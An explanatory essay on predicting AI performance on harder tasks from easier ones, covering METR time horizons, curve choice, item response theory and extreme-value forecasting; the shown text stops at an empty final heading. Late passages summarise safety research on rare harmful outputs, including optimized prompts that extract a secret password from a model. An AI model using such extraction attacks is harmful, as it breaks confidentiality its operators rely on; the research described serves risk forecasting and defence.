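# When can behavior on harder tasks be predicted from measurements on easier ones?

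## What does it mean to say that one task is harder than another?

Evaluators judge what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. They can test only tasks they have the resources to build and grade, so the hardest tasks in a test suite are often easier than the work people want the model to do. Suppose a team has tested a model on several hundred programming tasks, the longest of which takes a skilled engineer two hours. The model solves more than 90% of the five-minute tasks and about half of the two-hour ones. A manager now wants to know whether to give it jobs that take an engineer two days, or sixteen working hours, but nobody has tested the model on a job that long.

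Any answer is an extrapolation, meaning a prediction about tasks whose difficulty falls outside the tested range. The tested range is the span of difficulty covered by tasks the model has attempted. To extrapolate, the team needs a difficulty measure, which is a number that orders tasks from easy to hard, and a rule that relates this number to the model's chance of success.

People often confuse the manager's question, which is about how one fixed model will do on harder tasks, with two others. One is how a later model will do on the same tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of that kind that went wrong. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed at about half of the software tasks that take a human 24 hours. By early March METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already estimated that a new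 model succeeded at about half of the tasks that take a human about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The error was about the pace of progress between models, and someone who knew exactly how each existing model's success falls with task length could still make it.

The other question is whether results on test tasks carry over to real work of the same nominal length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its test tasks as self-contained, with success criteria a program can check, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a codebase. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), that agents inside the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The rate ranged by kind of work from 79% on checks of training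 runs to about 25% on complex code for running trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% reliability, benchmark-based projections give task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Those multiples depend on Naam's own conversion from a general capability index to METR's scale, so they are rough. Even so, a team could be right about two-day test tasks and still give the manager bad advice about real work.

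### Four ways to put tasks in order

The best-known measure of a task's difficulty for AI agents is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses this measure to put tasks of very different sizes on one scale. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes 1 minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

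METR gets most of these numbers by paying professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the geometric mean of 30 minutes and two hours is one hour). The numbers measure only how long humans take; agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

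Human time is a good difficulty measure only if whatever slows people down also makes models fail, which holds well on METR's software tasks and poorly in some other domains. It also treats duration as a property of the task, when it depends heavily on who is doing the work. Kwa and colleagues timed people on issues from METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At eight times, a contractor's two-day job is a maintainer's two-hour job, and the manager in the example had better find out which of them the estimate describes. (The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and fell short of what the maintainers' times would predict.)

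The numbers are also rough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of METR's 228 tasks lack a usable measurement and use a value from an expert instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the estimated task length a model can handle by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

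A structural count measures difficulty by the number of steps in a task, without timing anyone. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. An evaluator can make a harder puzzle by adding a disk, and everyone will agree on the count. But the count is a good measure of difficulty only if the number of moves is what makes the puzzle hard. Someone who knows the trick finds the nine-hundredth move no harder than the ninth, though a longer solution gives them more chances to slip. A more refined method weights the steps by difficulty. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, TaskSense, which breaks a job on a graphical interface into mental steps, gives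 each step a difficulty value and combines the values into a total. This works where somebody has a believable theory of the steps, but few two-day programming jobs have such a theory.

Having experts rate a task's difficulty takes less effort than having people do the task. SWE-bench Verified labels each of its 500 real software issues with an estimate of how long an engineer would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. This assumes that people can judge a task's difficulty without doing it. Kwa and colleagues found that the raters underestimated how long contractors would take, most of all on the easiest issues, perhaps because the raters had in mind an engineer who already knew the code. The top category also makes extrapolation harder, because a five-hour job and a five-week job get the same label.

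Finally, evaluators can rank tasks by how many models solve them, which doesn't require timing humans. If nine out of ten models solve one task and two out of ten solve another, the second is presumably harder. This assumes that different models find roughly the same tasks hard. The assumption holds for METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete. But the method can't measure the difficulty of tasks that every model fails. If no model can yet do the manager's two-day jobs, for example, the results show that those jobs are hard but not how hard they are. For one of their benchmarks, Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks that every model failed, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

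### An order is weaker than a scale

A difficulty measure can rank tasks without showing how much harder one is than another. Tower of Hanoi puzzles have the same order whether they are ranked by number of disks or by minimum number of moves, yet going from three disks to four adds 8 moves, and going from nine to ten adds 512. A success rate that falls in a straight line against the number of disks will not fall in a straight line against the number of moves. Extending a straight-line trend therefore gives different predictions on the two scales, and the order alone isn't enough to choose between them. With only an order, the team can tell the manager that the model should do no better on two-day jobs than on two-hour ones. To estimate how much worse the model will do, the team needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal changes in something relevant to success.

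The team needs a scale with equal steps in difficulty for the model, which equal steps in human time may not provide. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's 228 tasks by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and fitting a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, difficulty rose by close to the same amount with each doubling of human time. The step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much smaller for a model than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why new, longer tasks should follow the nearly straight part of the curve.

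### The success curve and the time horizon

The success curve is the probability that a given model succeeds, as a function of task difficulty. When human time is the difficulty measure, each point on the curve is an average over all the tasks of that length in some pool. Change the pool, and the curve may change with it. METR's standard choice of shape, the logistic curve, is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

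where p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% time horizon and b the slope. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the slope. That is what the 50% time horizon means: the human completion time of tasks at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The term (t/h)^b is the odds of failure, so each doubling of task length multiplies those odds by 2^b. A large b gives a sharp drop around the horizon, a small b a long, gentle decline.

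If the model in the example has h = 120 minutes and b = 0.8, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.74.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 75% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 16 hours | 16% |

Half the time is too unreliable for many purposes, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. To find it, set p to 0.8. The odds of failure are then 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, which gives (t/h)^b = 1/4 and hence

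t = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

With the example's values, the 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 21 minutes, which is 5.7 times shorter than the two-hour 50% horizon. This ratio is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 23 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons for real models because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

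The last two rows of the table are less trustworthy than the others because nobody tested the model at 8 or 16 hours. Those values come from the formula, which gives a number for any task length. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

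### Item response theory and BRIDGE

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from nothing but the record of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form each test-taker has one ability, a, and each task one difficulty, d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

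If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. One extra unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. A task counts as hard if even able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it solves hard tasks. These estimates depend on each other, but they become stable when enough models attempt overlapping sets of tasks. Only the differences between them are meaningful, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

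METR's success curve is this same formula with the difficulty fixed in advance. Setting d = b × ln(t) and a = b × ln(h) gives the logistic curve of the previous section. Kwa and colleagues base difficulty on how long a task takes humans, while item response theory estimates it from the models' results.

Item response theory orders tasks by difficulty and also measures the distance between them. The odds of success are always about 2.7 times higher on a task that is one unit easier. The units are equal in this sense because the analyst chose the logistic formula. Another S-shaped curve might fit the same results about as well and keep the tasks in the same order, but space them differently.

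BRIDGE tries to relate these arbitrary units to human time. Liu and colleagues pooled the results of many models on several benchmarks and fitted a version of the theory in which tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. For the METR tasks, which have human times, they plotted the logarithm of human time against estimated difficulty. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. On that scale, the manager's jump from two hours to sixteen is about two and a half units.

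Liu and colleagues used the line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed. They checked the method on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded times for the first human solution, and 92.3% of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the recorded time. For comparison, they asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate the times from the task descriptions. Both ranked the tasks broadly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

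The Cybench result is good evidence that technical tasks of this sort are harder for models when they take humans longer. It is weaker evidence that this relationship holds beyond the tested range, because the check covered only challenges that at least one model had solved, and a single straight line doesn't capture the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. BRIDGE makes it easier to place tasks on the human-time scale, but only if some model can already do them.

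### What a 50% success rate can mean

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might have an even chance of solving each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the other half. The success curve is the same in both cases because it averages over tasks.

Real models fall in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time determined the chance of success and repeated attempts were independent.

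The difference matters to the manager if the model gets three tries at each two-hour task and somebody can recognize a correct result. If each try is a coin flip, at least one succeeds on 87.5% of tasks. If the model always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, the figure stays at 50%. With GPT-5's pattern of thirds, and even odds on the mixed tasks, it is about 62%.

The evaluators also have less evidence than it seems. Six runs on each of ten tasks give sixty results, but if most tasks have the same outcome every time, those sixty results carry little more information about an eleventh task than ten would. How long a task takes a person also doesn't explain why the model always succeeds at one two-hour task and always fails at another. Even if the predicted 16% success rate for two-day jobs is exactly right, the model might have about a one-in-six chance on each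 job, or it might reliably do one job in six without the manager yet being able to tell which.

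## Why can curves that agree on easy tasks disagree on hard ones?

The team got its 16% estimate for sixteen-hour jobs by applying a formula to results from tasks of two hours or less. Many other curves fit those results equally well. A curve could match the team's up to two hours and then keep falling, level off at 45%, or drop to zero at two hours and one minute. These curves all give the same predictions for every task the model has attempted, so results from those tasks can't show which one is right. Ten thousand more runs of the same tasks would only measure the shared part of the curves more precisely.

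Curves that agree on easy tasks can disagree on hard ones because the data do not determine the curve outside the tested range. Inside that range, mild assumptions such as smoothness are enough to estimate the curve from plentiful data. Outside it, extrapolation is impossible without additional assumptions, according to Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*. Choosing a formula for the curve supplies those assumptions and makes predictions easy to calculate. But Buriticá and Engelke (2024) point out in *Progression* that such strong assumptions are hardest to justify where data are sparse or absent, which is where extrapolation requires them.

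Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, define extrapolation uncertainty as how far apart two functions can be at a given distance beyond the data if they agree perfectly wherever there are data. It depends on which functions the analyst is willing to consider. For straight lines it is zero, since two lines that agree over any stretch agree everywhere. For functions required only to never change direction, it is infinite, though success rates can differ by at most 1 because they must stay between 0 and 1. Running more tests reduces sampling noise but not extrapolation uncertainty.

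### Two curves that nearly coincide up to two hours

A curve that drops to zero at two hours and one minute may seem like a philosopher's example. The trouble also arises with smooth curves that analysts really use. Curve A is the logistic curve from the running example, and Curve B is a Weibull curve, a shape familiar from studies of how long machine parts last:

A = 1 / (1 + (t/120)^0.8)

B = exp(−ln 2 × (t/120)^0.6)

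Here t is the human time in minutes, and the factor ln 2 (about 0.69) makes B equal 50% at two hours, as A does. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis that fitted Weibull curves to time-horizon data and found exponents between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, so B is a plausible choice.

| Human time for the task | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97.9% | 96.2% |
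| 5 minutes | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| 15 minutes | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| 1 hour | 63.5% | 63.3% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| 16 hours | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| 20 hours | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| 200 hours | 2.5% | 0.002% |

Between one minute and two hours, curves A and B differ by at most about 2.5 percentage points. At 20 hours, A is more than twice as high as B. At 200 hours, A predicts one success in about 41 attempts, while B predicts one in about 59,000.

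The curves diverge on long tasks because doubling the task length affects their success rates differently once success is rare. On Curve A, each doubling then cuts the success rate by a little over 40%, from 14% at 20 hours to 8% at 40 hours and 5% at 80. On Curve B, each doubling raises the success rate to the power 1.52, which reduces a rate near 1 only slightly but removes most of a small one. The rate falls from 6% at 20 hours to 1.5% at 40 and 0.2% at 80. The curves differ little on short tasks, where both success rates are high.

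How many runs would it take to tell the curves apart without going past two hours? Suppose the team spreads independent runs evenly over the doublings between one minute and two hours. It wants an 80% chance of rejecting the wrong curve and accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the right one. An average run then shifts the log of the likelihood ratio between the curves by only about 0.0024, and the usual approximation gives

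n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² / (2 × 0.0024) ≈ 1,300 runs

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for those two error rates. At 20 hours, about 100 runs would do the same job.

Even 1,300 runs is too low an estimate, because that figure is for two curves fixed in advance. An analyst who believed in the Weibull shape would adjust its two parameters to fit the data. If the truth is Curve A, the closest Weibull curve has an exponent of about 0.71 and passes through 48% at two hours. It stays within one percentage point of A over nearly the whole range and differs by two points at the end. Telling the two apart takes about 23,000 runs. Although this curve fits A better than Curve B does below two hours, its prediction of 2.4% at 20 hours is even further from A's 14% than Curve B's was.

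For comparison, a model typically attempts each of METR's 228 tasks eight times, for a total of about 1,800 runs. Those runs cover a wider range of lengths than the example does, but they are far from independent, because repeated attempts at one task often have the same outcome. Statisticians have long had trouble telling similar curves apart. A survey of tests for distinguishing the logistic curve from the similar probit curve, *choosing between logit and probit models* (2016), calls the available tools "only modestly effective". Trends across successive models are also hard to tell apart. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four trend shapes fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

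With enough runs, the team could reject every Weibull curve. That still would not show that Curve A holds beyond two hours, because a curve that matches A up to two hours and then drops below it would pass the same tests.

The team also cannot use the curve to work out why the model fails and then extend the curve from that explanation. Zhao proves that a success curve of exactly A's form can arise in at least three ways. The chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far, may decrease, stay constant or increase as the task goes on. All three produce the same curve if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty in the right way.

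### Bounds from weak assumptions

Most people would accept that a model's success rate does not rise as tasks get harder. Under this assumption, the rate on the hardest tasks measured is an upper bound for anything harder. If the model succeeds at half of the two-hour tasks, it succeeds at no more than half of the sixteen-hour ones. But it could fail all of the sixteen-hour tasks, because a curve that drops to zero just past two hours also fits the assumption.

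A range from 0 to 50% can be enough to settle a decision. A manager who needs 80% reliability can rule the model out for two-day jobs without knowing anything more about the curve. A manager who would accept one success in ten still can't decide, because the true rate could be above or below 10%.

To lift the floor, the team must limit how fast success can fall. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the slope outside the tested range is never more extreme than the slopes inside it. If the tested part of the curve is Curve A, the steepest fall is at the two-hour edge, where success drops at a rate of 13.9 percentage points per doubling of task length. Four hours is one doubling away and sixteen hours is three, so the floors are

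4 hours: 50 − 13.9 ≈ 36%

16 hours: 50 − 3 × 13.9 ≈ 8%

With the ceiling at 50%, the band is 14 points wide at four hours and 42 points wide at sixteen. The floor reaches zero at about 24 hours, and beyond that the slope limit no longer narrows the band. Under Pfister and Bühlmann's rule, the curve also can't become flatter than its flattest tested stretch, but that only lowers the ceiling at sixteen hours from 50% to 47%. The band is this narrow only if the team knows the tested part of the curve exactly. With real data, sampling error widens it further.

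Shen and Meinshausen show that, in general, two functions that agree on the data and have slopes no steeper than L can differ by up to 2Lδ at a distance δ beyond the data, because one may rise while the other falls. If success can only fall as tasks get harder, two curves can differ by at most Lδ, which is the 13.9 points per doubling above.

A slope limit, however plausible, is an assumption about tasks nobody has run. Curve B breaks the limit. At its steepest point, which is at about 3 hours 40 minutes and outside the tested range, B falls at 15.3 points per doubling. By four hours it is at 35%, just below the floor.

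The limit, like a straight-line trend, depends on the difficulty scale. When difficulty is measured in minutes of human time, Curve A is steepest at the other end of the range, among the one-minute tasks, where success falls by about 1.7 points per extra minute. If that limit is applied from two hours onward, the floor reaches zero at two and a half hours instead of 24. Stronger assumptions can narrow the band, but each needs its own justification.

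### Good fits and narrow intervals

A close fit to the tested tasks is a good reason for confidence about similar tasks, but it can mean little for others. Shen and Meinshausen trained neural networks to predict the level of one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the readings. The networks had between three and nine layers, and each design had ten random starts. When trained by ordinary regression, the networks did well on the readings they had learned from, but their predictions for higher readings varied widely, especially among the networks with more layers.

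A narrow confidence interval doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction either. Suppose Curve A is the true curve and two analysts receive the same 2,000 independent runs on tasks of up to two hours. One fits a logistic curve and typically reports a 95% interval of about 9% to 20% for the success rate on 20-hour tasks. The other fits a Weibull curve and typically reports about 0.5% to 7%. The intervals don't overlap, but the Weibull analyst has little reason to suspect a mistake, because a standard test would reject the Weibull shape less than one time in five. With 20,000 runs, the intervals shrink to roughly 12–15% and 1.5–3.6%, but the two estimates stay about as far apart.

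Each interval gives the range of parameter values compatible with the data, assuming the curve has the chosen shape. Bootstrap intervals usually rely on the same assumption. The analyst resamples the dataset many times, refits the curve to each resample, and reports how much the results vary. METR resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, so its intervals reflect which tasks happened to be in the suite, a large source of uncertainty. But every refit uses a logistic curve, so the variation between refits can't show what would happen if that shape were wrong.

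Cross-validation comes closer to a real test because it scores predictions on results not used in the fit. But the held-out tasks usually have much the same lengths as the rest, so curves that nearly coincide over those lengths get nearly the same score. METR found that logistic, Weibull and more flexible curves did about equally well when it held out one task family at a time. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for the strongest AIs, a flexible relation between human time and difficulty gave nearly the same success curves as a straight line. They warn that checks on a straight-line model will not reveal a bend in the relation on longer tasks.

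The decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 had the same structure. The forecast the night before was for 31°F. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, and engineers worried that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail in the cold. The 23 earlier flights, with six joints each, provided 138 observations of damage or no damage. Dalal and colleagues later fitted a logistic curve to these data. Their bootstrap, which assumed the logistic form throughout, gave a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1 for the probability that a joint's primary O-ring would be damaged at 31°F.

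Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, redid the analysis with six models. One assumed that temperature made no difference, which the data nearly ruled out. The other five gave nearly the same curve over the temperatures of past flights, but at 31°F their average estimates ranged from 54% to 97%. Three of the five differed only in which S-shaped curve they used, and the data barely distinguished them. After all 138 results, the probabilities assigned to these three models were 28%, 29% and 30%.

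Combining the six models widened the 90% interval for the chance of damage to between 0.33 and 1. Draper estimated that the logistic analysis had assumed as much information as about three actual observations at 31°F would provide, compared with about one for the combined analysis. Another analysis he cites, which assumed little more than that risk never falls as the temperature drops, could not narrow the range any further. In this case, the extra uncertainty strengthened the case against launching, because even a 0.33 chance of damage was alarming.

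Averaging over several curves is better than trusting one, but the average covers only the possibilities someone included. In Draper's other example, ten economic models run in the early 1980s on the same "reference" scenario predicted a 1986 oil price of about $39 a barrel on average, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. Draper widened the analysis to all twelve scenarios the forecasters had considered and added an allowance for each model's own error. The wider analysis gave a 1% chance of a price below about $14, and the actual price was about $13.

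## Which assumptions allow a curve to be extended past the data?

Choosing one curve or averaging over several requires a reason to exclude the others. One such reason is the assumption that the curve is logistic, and another is the assumption that the risk of failure is constant at every step of a task. Statisticians have also found assumptions that determine the curve for some distance past the data without fixing a formula for all of it. These use information that a plain success curve leaves out, such as the spread of scores among tasks of the same length or the results of stronger models.

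### Noise that acts before the curve

Tasks of the same length don't all produce the same result. Ordinary regression treats this scatter as something added to the outcome:

Y = f(X) + noise

Here X is the difficulty, for example the number of doublings of human time, and Y is the model's score. Shen and Meinshausen study an alternative in which the noise changes the difficulty, and the curve then converts the changed difficulty into a score:

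Y = g(X + noise)

Suppose a two-hour task is as hard for the model as a typical four-hour task. Under the second equation, the model scores the same on it as on a typical four-hour task, so the result provides information about the curve at four hours. Under the first equation, a low score on a two-hour task is a typical two-hour score plus bad luck, perhaps from an erratic grader.

An example shows how a team could use this. Suppose it scores each attempt from 0 to 100 and gets these results:

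| Human time for the task | Median score | Score that a tenth of attempts fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80 | 70 |
| 1 hour | 70 | 55 |
| 2 hours | 55 | 38 |

On 30-minute tasks, a tenth of attempts score below 70, which is the median for one-hour tasks. The hardest tenth of 30-minute tasks are therefore at least as hard as typical tasks twice as long. The same pattern holds for one-hour tasks, where a tenth of attempts score below 55, the median for two-hour tasks. If it also holds for two-hour tasks, the median for four-hour tasks should be 38, but nobody has run a four-hour task.

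Shen and Meinshausen prove a general version of this result. If g is smooth and always falls (or always rises), and the noise added before g is applied can be arbitrarily large in both directions, the distribution of scores at the tested difficulties determines the distribution at every other difficulty. If the noise is added after g is applied, the same conditions put no constraint on predictions outside the tested range.

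Noise in real data is bounded, which limits how far the method can extend the curve. If the hardest two-hour tasks are no harder for the model than typical eight-hour tasks, the results determine the median score only up to eight hours. Extending the curve further again requires an assumption such as a limit on its slope.

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, fits a neural network to the whole distribution of outcomes instead of only the average. They tested it on 590 splits of real datasets, training on the low or high values of one variable and predicting at the remaining values. In 12% of the splits, engression's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method. Networks trained by ordinary least squares missed by that much in 41% of the splits, and straight lines did in 34%.

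Pass/fail results carry too little information for this method. The model passes when X + noise is below some threshold and fails when it is above, so g is a step function. The theorem doesn't apply because a step function doesn't fall steadily.

The team can't tell from its results how common it is for a task to be much easier than its length suggests. In the running example, the model passes half of the two-hour tasks, so its threshold is at the difficulty of a typical two-hour task. It can pass a sixteen-hour task only if that task is at least three doublings easier than its length suggests. Some two-hour tasks may be that much easier than usual, but the model also passes those that are only slightly easier, so the results look the same. Curves A and B nearly coincide up to two hours, but logistic noise produces Curve A, while a noise distribution in which unusually easy tasks are much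 rarer produces Curve B.

A graded score can separate these cases. If a model scores at least as well on 5% of two-hour tasks as it does on a typical 15-minute task, those tasks are easier than a typical two-hour task by at least three doublings of task length. The model should then score at least as well on 5% of sixteen-hour tasks as it does on a typical two-hour task. If the typical two-hour score is the passing mark, the predicted success rate at sixteen hours is 5%.

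This prediction would fail if the scatter came from the grader, or if it were larger among long tasks than among short ones. The team can check for both within the tested range by comparing scores across rows, as in the table. It is harder to rule out that long tasks might cause failures that hard short tasks don't, for example because the model loses track of decisions it made hours earlier. A hard two-hour task would then be a poor substitute for a typical four-hour one. Scores also stop being informative once many attempts get zero, because the curve is flat there.

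Assuming that the noise enters at the wrong point can produce a definite but wrong answer. Shen and Meinshausen work through a case in which the true curve is quadratic, the noise is added after the curve is applied, and the data cover only two difficulties. As the sample grows, engression converges to the straight line through the averages at those two difficulties.

METR's data probably contain noise both before and after the success curve. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a statistical model to the data in which a task can be harder or easier than expected from the time it takes humans, which is noise before the curve. The model also allows extra variation after the curve for particular pairings of AI and task. But they analyzed passes and fails, so the noise before the curve provides little information about longer tasks.

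### Regular behavior near the edge of the data

Buriticá and Engelke make an assumption that can hold even if noise is added to the curve's output. Their method, progression, uses the fact that a complicated relation often becomes simpler when the analyst replaces values with their ranks. If Y always rises with X and there is no noise, the highest 1% of Y values occur at the highest 1% of X values, so plotting rank against rank gives a straight line whatever the shape of the curve.

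Noise spoils this in the middle of the data, but the relation often becomes nearly straight at the extremes. To state this formally, Buriticá and Engelke use the ranks to convert X and Y into new variables, X\* and Y\*, that both follow the same standard bell-like distribution with exponential tails. They assume that for large values x\*,

median of Y\* given X\* = x\*  ≈  a·x\* + b·(x\*)^β

where a is between −1 and 1, β is at least 0 and less than 1, and the error shrinks to zero as x\* grows. In practice they set β to 0, which leaves a straight line.

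To predict past the data, the analyst extends this line and converts the result back to the original units. The conversion requires estimates of how often X and Y take values larger than any in the sample, which come from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a dataset. Under these assumptions, the relative error of the predicted median approaches zero as the sample grows and the fit concentrates on more extreme data. The range of this guarantee depends on how regular the tails of X and Y are. The noise must also not have much heavier tails than the signal.

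In simulations with 1,000 data points and noise added to the curve's output, both progression and engression followed square-root, quadratic and cubic curves well past most of the data. Progression overestimated the quadratic curve, and engression seemed to underestimate the slope of the cubic one. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, predicted a constant beyond the data.

Progression is a poor fit for success rates because its theorem covers outcomes without an upper limit, and a success rate can't exceed 100%. It might suit a quantity such as the cost of a model's attempt, which can keep growing with task length. Progression also assumes that task length (X) has no upper limit, so that longer tasks appear occasionally as the sample grows. A test suite that stops at two hours because nobody built longer tasks doesn't meet this assumption.

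An analyst with a suitable outcome measure can check whether the converted data look straight near the longest measured tasks, and whether the prediction changes when the fit starts at a different task length. Leaving the longest tasks out of the fit and predicting their results is a stronger check. None of these checks would reveal a limit that affects only tasks longer than those measured, such as the amount of text a model can process at once.

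### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Extreme value theory can also predict the worst result in a large sample from a smaller sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how likely a model is to produce dangerous instructions after release when it produced none in testing. A developer might test the model on a thousand queries before release, while users will send it billions.

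Pass/fail results are again too coarse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

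Jones and colleagues therefore measure, for each query, the probability p that a single response shows the unwanted behavior. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that among the highest scores,

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

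ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

If a is −2, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by about 3.2. If the one-in-1,000 query has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behavior, the chance is about 1 in 700 for the one-in-10,000 query and 1 in 8 for the one-in-100,000 query. A model can therefore look very safe on a thousand queries and still produce the behavior soon after release.

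To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they computed the probability that each query would produce a specific harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250.

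The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low, which gives developers false confidence, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries missed the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as seeking power, where the probabilities were higher and the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 0.05.

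These extrapolations are to many more queries, not to harder tasks. Jones and colleagues draw the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and they say that they study only a change in number. The test could therefore have included a query that turns up once in 50,000 draws, whereas no sample of tasks limited to two hours can include a sixteen-hour job. With a suitable score, the method might predict the worst result among 90,000 two-hour tasks from 900 of them. To learn about longer tasks from that result, the team would still have to assume that an unusually hard two-hour task is like a typical longer one, which is the assumption behind engression.

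Even a sample from a single source may lack the inputs that matter most. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They identify several sources of error. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low, and a rare kind of input missing from the test makes it too low.

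The effect of a missing kind of input can be seen in a game where a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts are attacks that Schwarzer and Niekum optimized to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the test set contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary attacks, and there is no sign in those results that the line will fail.

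Small changes in the source of the queries can also matter a great deal. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by common statistical measures yet differ by any amount in their extremes if the deployment is large enough. Angell and colleagues found that forecasts from one set of queries worked well for unseen queries, but that harmless rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude.

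Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the assumptions are closer to true. In the password game, training a model to make the forecast more accurate reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training required results from deployment-sized sets of prompts, so testing at that scale is still necessary.

### One difficulty scale for many models

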